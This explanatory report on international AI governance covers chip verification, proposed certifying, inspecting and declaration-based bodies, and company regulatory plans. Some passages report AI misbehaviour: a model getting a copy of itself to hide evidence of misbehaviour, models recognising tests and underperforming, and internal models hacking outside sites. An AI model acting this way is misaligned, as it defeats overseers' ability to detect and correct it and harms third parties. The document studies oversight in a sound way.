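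Such meters cannot show what the chips are calculating. A training run of 10²⁵ operations might also be hard to pick out in a data centre many times larger than the run requires. Developers can rent computers in another country, and smugglers can divert chips before anyone registers them. After training, someone can copy the model to a site that no inspector knows about.

More ambitious designs would build verification into the chips themselves, so that a chip could confirm a fact about a training run, such as the number of operations, without revealing the model or the data. Experts disagree widely about whether this could work between rival states. According to the board, the most optimistic estimate is that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that it is impossible. Even if the optimists are right, a verification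 scheme would still have to account for the many chips already in use.

Confidential computing, a feature of the newest chips, might help with testing. One side supplies a secret model and the other a secret set of questions. Both inspect the program that runs the test, and each learns only the final score. The board doubts that this would withstand every attack by a determined state. Alternatively, both sides could build and guard a neutral data centre together.

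None of these methods can establish everything a model is able or inclined to do. Researchers cannot yet reliably read a model's capabilities from its internal workings, so they infer them from its behaviour, which may change when the model recognises a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and reported that OpenAI had caught attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught these attempts, but warned that a later model with fewer observed incidents might only have learned to avoid detection, and that ruling this out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI voluntarily gave METR some of that access, but neither the US nor the Chinese government has offered it to the other.

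## How would the proposed AI bodies work, and where would they fail?

Under most proposals, an international AI body would check something less sensitive than a frontier developer, usually a government's laws or a country's supply of chips, so it would not have to send foreign experts into the company.

### Certifying governments

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave each state to regulate its own companies. The idea comes from aviation, shipping and FATF. To qualify, a state would have to write the organisation's minimum standards into its law and show that its regulator could enforce them. A state without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but would still have to impose any penalties itself.

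The standards could require licences for large models, for the companies that train them and for data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips. Data-centre operators would have to account for every chip they bought and refuse to rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

Members would enforce the standards by banning AI products whose supply chain included an uncertified state, and could also refuse to export chips to that state. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification. Suppose 30 states have joined and one wants to keep buying a cheap model from an uncertified country. Without this condition, the other 29 would have to agree to punish it, and each would prefer to leave that to someone else. With it, the state would lose its certificate unless the others acted together to spare it. But if a state with a very large market left, the remaining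 members would have to stop trading with it or lose their own certificates, and many might leave too.

The 2023 proposal leaves open how the organisation would vote. It lists weighted votes, permanent seats and consensus as ways to give powerful states more influence. It also suggests reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries at any given time, while still giving other countries a voice.

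National regulators would protect trade secrets, since only they would have access to the companies' internal information. But the people writing the standards would still need to know roughly what the best developers can do. If an American company found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computation, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations should fall to 10²⁴. Explaining the change would reveal to rivals that such a method exists. The United States could recommend the lower figure without giving a reason, but other members would then have less reason to accept it.

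The scheme covers only civilian AI. A government could therefore comply fully while its armed forces built a model that no regulator would let a company release.

### Inspectors on the nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on the fact that inspectors can measure nuclear material. States without nuclear weapons declare what they have, and inspectors check each plant's accounts:

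material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40, ships 30 and ends with 507, then 3 kilograms are missing. Measurement error may explain some of that. The agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so it aims to detect a loss of that size before anyone could turn the plutonium into a weapon. It uses seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

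The system also depends on a political bargain. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and does not oblige them to accept these inspections. All five wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. When the agency's 35-member board finds a violation, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, where the same five states each have a veto. A determined state can still leave. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006.

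*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlined an International AI Agency that would monitor whether governments properly regulated frontier developers. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI. It would grow out of the network of national AI institutes, beginning with joint evaluations and later trying out audits and inspections of data centres. A separate agreement would bar exports of advanced chips to any state whose regulation the agency had not certified. Each chip would have an identity number in a registry, and auditors would randomly check that chips were where their owners claimed.

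Chips are well suited to such controls. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the nuclear-related goods under multinational export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. But the plan assumes that the most capable models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power. Belfield accepts that the case for the plan would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, removed that need.

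*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy point out that AI is a general-purpose technology which private companies develop, that it is hard to detect, and that governments disagree about its dangers. The accounting formula suggests a further difficulty, because copying a model, unlike stealing plutonium, leaves nothing missing. An AI inspectorate could therefore keep accounts of chips but not of models.

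Trager and colleagues reject the nuclear model partly because inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty cover only states without nuclear weapons. An AI agency that similarly exempted the leading powers would leave out the United States and China, where most of the dangerous models would be. Trager and colleagues also think the Security Council is too political and too slow to handle violations.

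Hatz defends the comparison by arguing that it is also useful to learn why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. One study in the review, on American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Inspecting a frontier model would raise the same problem.

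### A board founded by declaration

Trager (2026), published in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026, outlines a version of the 2023 proposal that governments could set up within months. Trager, who led that proposal, sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI development. He suggests that a summit or a meeting of ministers create a new standards organisation by declaration, as the G7 did with FATF in a short paragraph in 1989.

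Members would adopt safety standards together and write them into national rules. The standards might require outside evaluation of models or prohibit the release of those that pose severe biological risks. They might also allow AI systems to develop their own successors only under strict supervision and only if people could stop the process. The organisation would certify countries that met the standards and flag those that did not. Members would trade AI technology only with certified countries.

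Much of the checking would be cheap because laws are public. For example, the organisation would not need inspectors to find out whether American law requires companies to report AI incidents. To learn whether companies obey the law, it would collect data from the firms that supply computing power to frontier developers, and leading developers would agree to share information directly. This goes further than the 2023 plan, which mostly left such data with national regulators, though it did allow for an international register of chips.

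Trager expects the United States and China to join if enough of their trading partners do, since those partners control essential parts of the supply chain. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that print circuits, South Korea memory, and Germany optical equipment. But all three countries also depend on American technology and protection. The shipping talks showed how quickly governments can change their votes when the United States threatens them.

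Founding the body by declaration would be faster than using a treaty, as some governments want, because national parliaments would not have to ratify it. According to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, at September's UN General Assembly Türkiye called for a UN convention and Singapore called for a framework convention, a treaty that usually sets general duties and leaves the details for later.

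The G20 could produce a declaration. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* reports, citing Politico, that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to agree on an AI "pact" at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. Few people know what form it would take. One senior figure familiar with the British discussions spoke of building it almost like a coalition of the willing, which would not need every G20 member at the start.

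### What the AI companies asked for

The chief executives of the three leading American developers each published a proposal in June and July 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the FAA. According to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, outside testers would examine every model above a computing threshold for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the agency could block a release or fine a company in proportion to its revenue. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum led by the United States.

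Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, AI companies would fund it and the US government would back it. Independent technical experts would hold most of the board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. At first, companies would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models from any country would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Start-ups and universities would be exempt.

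OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The name Standards Authority for Frontier AI comes from a report by The Information (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

FINRA would be hard to copy. American law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join it. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve most of its rules, and FINRA can fine or expel its members. Without a law requiring membership, an AI body could only offer companies a good reputation. Hassabis thinks that would attract them at first, because being tested would mark a company as important.

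The companies have good reasons to want this. After the June suspension of Anthropic's models, an agreed procedure would be valuable to any developer. A body with government backing would also reduce the legal risk of a slowdown, since competitors that agree between themselves to delay their products may break antitrust law. Anthropic has said it wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", in a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress.

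The companies would also pay the organisation that judges their products. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies worked under a similar arrangement and gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. An independent board helps, but the body should also have a guaranteed budget, so that no company can threaten to stop paying after a bad result.

Independence from the government also matters. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. Critics quoted by TechCentral fear that Hassabis's plan would still let Washington switch models off, and do so more smoothly than it did in June. A foreign government would have even more reason to worry because it would have no vote.

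Outside the United States, the proposed authority would have little power over a company that refused its tests. Hassabis does not explain how the authority would make Chinese developers submit their models. A Chinese company might lose the American market once testing became mandatory there, but it could still sell everywhere else.

### No new body

Governments could also leave standard-setting to existing institutions. National AI institutes would develop tests together and pass them to ISO, IEC or the ITU, which would publish them as standards under their usual voting rules. Each government would then decide whether to write the standard into law. A government that refused would lose nothing directly, though its companies might have to meet the standard to sell abroad.

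In 2023 many people wanted one global AI institution. By March 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported, this idea had faded and many expected several overlapping institutions instead. The Bennett School (2026) defends such an arrangement with the principle of functional equivalence, under which countries can use different methods if they achieve the same result. For example, one country might license frontier models while another requires an outside audit before release.

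Someone still has to judge whether two methods achieve the same result. If each government judges its own methods, a lenient government can call almost anything equivalent. Aviation authorities deal with this by examining each other's systems before they recognise each other's certificates, and AI regulators would probably have to do the same.

The great advantage of this approach is that the American and Chinese standards institutes already vote in the same committee. The approach suits vocabulary, incident reports and the less sensitive test methods, but it offers no new way to make governments apply tests they dislike.

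### One test, three designs

Suppose an international standard requires an independent laboratory to test every frontier model on 50 simulated network break-ins before release. If the model completes more than five, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the test. The three designs for a new intergovernmental body would handle this rule differently.

| Design | Who adopts the test | Who can block it | What a refusing state loses |
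|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of states | The organisation's board, then each member in its own law | Any board member under consensus; no single one under majority voting | Sales of AI products to members, and possibly their chips |
| Inspectorate | The agency, then each state that accepts its safeguards | Any state, on its own territory; the five veto powers, if penalties need the Security Council | Imports of advanced chips |
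| Board founded by declaration | The members jointly, then each in its national rules | Any member, if the board decides by consensus as FATF does | Trade in AI technology with members, and its good standing on a public list |

If the United States and China both joined, each would test its own companies' models under certification. The organisation would check that each country had the required law and a regulator with the staff to apply it. The present American process would fail this check because it is voluntary. But Chinese officials could not tell whether an American model had completed 4 break-ins or 14, and American officials would know as little about Chinese models. The board founded by declaration could use data from computing providers to detect that a company had trained a large model and never submitted it. Only an inspectorate could watch the test, and both governments would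 have to give its staff access to their best models.

If only the United States stayed out, members would have to ban the products of the country with the most AI computing power. American companies would lose foreign sales, and a rough calculation shows when they would mind. Suppose a company earns a share *s* of its revenue in member countries, and the test delays its products by a month. The delay costs it at most a twelfth of a year's revenue, so it would want its government to join if:

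*s* > 1/12, or about 8 per cent

A company with revenue of $60 billion a year, 30 per cent of it from member countries, would lose $18 billion a year if it were excluded from those countries, and at most $5 billion from delay. It would therefore have a strong reason to lobby for joining. But the US government could threaten the members instead, and they might well exempt American models to avoid losing access to them.

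If China were the only country to stay out, it would lose less, because American controls already restrict its access to chips. Members could stop Chinese companies from selling them AI services. They would struggle to stop people from downloading the models that many Chinese developers publish for free, but they could ban commercial products that contain those models.

In both cases, the leading power inside the agreement would be testing while its rival raced. That is its worst outcome in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, so it would probably leave. An inspectorate would make its position worse, because inspectors could enter its laboratories but not its rival's.

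If both stayed out, the remaining members would have about a tenth of the computing power, so an inspectorate would have little to inspect and the members would depend on the attraction of their markets. Certifying states would then have a serious flaw, because an American company that willingly took the test and passed would still be shut out if its government had no certificate. Members could admit such companies one by one, but that would remove much of the pressure on the American government to join. The EU can already evaluate models that companies sell in Europe, whatever their home governments think, so a group of countries with similar laws might do better to recognise each other's test results.

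The timing of the test is a problem in all three designs. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked outside organisations' sites, according to the Center for American Progress. A test before release would have come too late to prevent this. The rule should therefore require a test before a developer gives a model internet access, even for internal research.

### Do Washington and Beijing have anything to gain?

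Chatham House argues that neither the United States nor China can currently accept an enforceable agreement. The United States can regulate its companies at home if it wants to, so it has no incentive to bind them by treaty. China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* adds that states see AI as a source of military advantage, so even a limited slowdown would require trust that does not exist.

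Supporters of a slowdown reply that the U.S. and China do not need to trust each other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) disputes the claim that the monitoring technology is inadequate and puts the responsibility on politicians. But as the previous section described, experts still disagree about whether some of that technology can work between rival states.

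The stronger reply concerns what the two governments stand to lose. In the earlier table on testing and racing, each government gained 1 by racing, whatever the other did. That table left out accidents. Suppose each government that races also adds a probability *p* of a disaster that would cost both countries 20. Racing then pays only if:

1 > 20*p*, or *p* < 5 per cent

If the risk of an accident is above 5 per cent, a government does better to test its models even if it expects its rival to cheat. Below 5 per cent, an agreement still needs a way to detect cheating quickly and penalise it. The figures are invented, but they show that the dispute is partly about how dangerous the models are. An American official who thinks an accident very unlikely, or who thinks losing the race to China would be a disaster too, will see little to gain from any of these bodies. Better evidence about accidents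 could change that official's mind even if relations with China stayed the same.

### Would the rules protect the companies that are already ahead?

A test costs roughly the same for every company, so a $20 million test would take about 0.03 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $60 billion and 20 per cent of the revenue of one earning $100 million. A committee made up largely of established developers could also choose tests that suit their own products.

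Belfield answers that a high computing threshold covers only the few companies able to train frontier models, and each does so only once or twice a year. For them, the test is a small part of the total cost. Hassabis's exemption for start-ups follows the same reasoning. These answers are fairly convincing today, but a newcomer that catches up through better methods would lose its exemption just as it became a serious competitor. Charging companies in proportion to their revenue would solve most of this problem.

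The rules could also protect the lead of countries that are already ahead. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union, which did not yet have a bomb, rejected it. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

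China could say the same of a body that controlled access to chips and reserved seats for the most advanced countries, and countries without frontier developers would have a similar complaint. Belfield, like Trager and colleagues, would therefore combine restrictions with wider access to AI technology. That access would have to be valuable enough to make up for the restrictions, and neither proposal can guarantee that the United States would provide it.

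### When a certificate misleads

A weak body might do harm by making people feel safer than they are. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous. A test that catches 8 of them, and wrongly fails none of the others, passes 92 models, of which 2 are dangerous. The chance that a certified model is dangerous is then about 2 per cent, down from 10 per cent without the test. If the models detect the test and underperform on it, it might catch only 2. It would then pass 98 models, 8 of them dangerous, and the risk would fall only to about 8 per cent, although buyers would see the same certificate.

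Certifying governments adds a further difficulty, because a state may have an excellent law and a regulator too small to apply it, as audits of aviation and banking found in many countries. Regroup Playbook notes that AI developers have begun to give outside evaluators the same access as their own staff, which raises the question of who should check those evaluators. Firms that want to sell AI audits do not yet have a benchmark that all countries recognise.

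Defenders of a modest start can point to how influential the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) became. A certificate can state what the testers tried, what access they had and when the result expires. These disclosures matter most if passing a test protects a company from legal liability. A government should not grant that protection until independent laboratories have repeated the results and tried to fool the test.

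### Waiting for a crisis

The Basel Committee was created after a shock, and FATF's rules on terrorist financing also came after one. According to Enikos, Burnham has a similar precedent in mind, Gordon Brown's use of Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Governments may therefore refuse a serious AI agreement until an accident convinces them that AI is more dangerous than they thought.

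Nuclear history gives only partial support to this view. According to studies that Hatz reviews, the shock of the atomic bomb led governments between 1944 and 1951 to consider ideas that would normally have seemed naive, but that period ended without international control. By the time of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, more than 20 years after Hiroshima, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading.

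The security incidents of 2026 have not produced a binding agreement either. After the hacking incidents in July, the companies paused some training, then largely resumed it with stronger safeguards. Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI* reports that, more recently, an apparently AI-aided attack forced Britain's work and pensions ministry offline, and Anthropic delayed its next model to make it safer. Officials now take the subject more seriously, but most of the action has come from individual companies and governments. A larger accident could push governments further toward acting alone, with each one cutting off foreign access to its own models.

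If an American company's AI agent shut down a Chinese hospital by accident, Beijing might well treat it as an attack. Common rules on what an agent must log, and on who may read the logs afterwards, would make it easier for the two governments to establish the cause and agree on it. Governments could set those rules now, through committees on which both countries already sit. The two countries would also need to agree on a group of experts in advance, because neither would be likely to accept the other's choice during the emergency.
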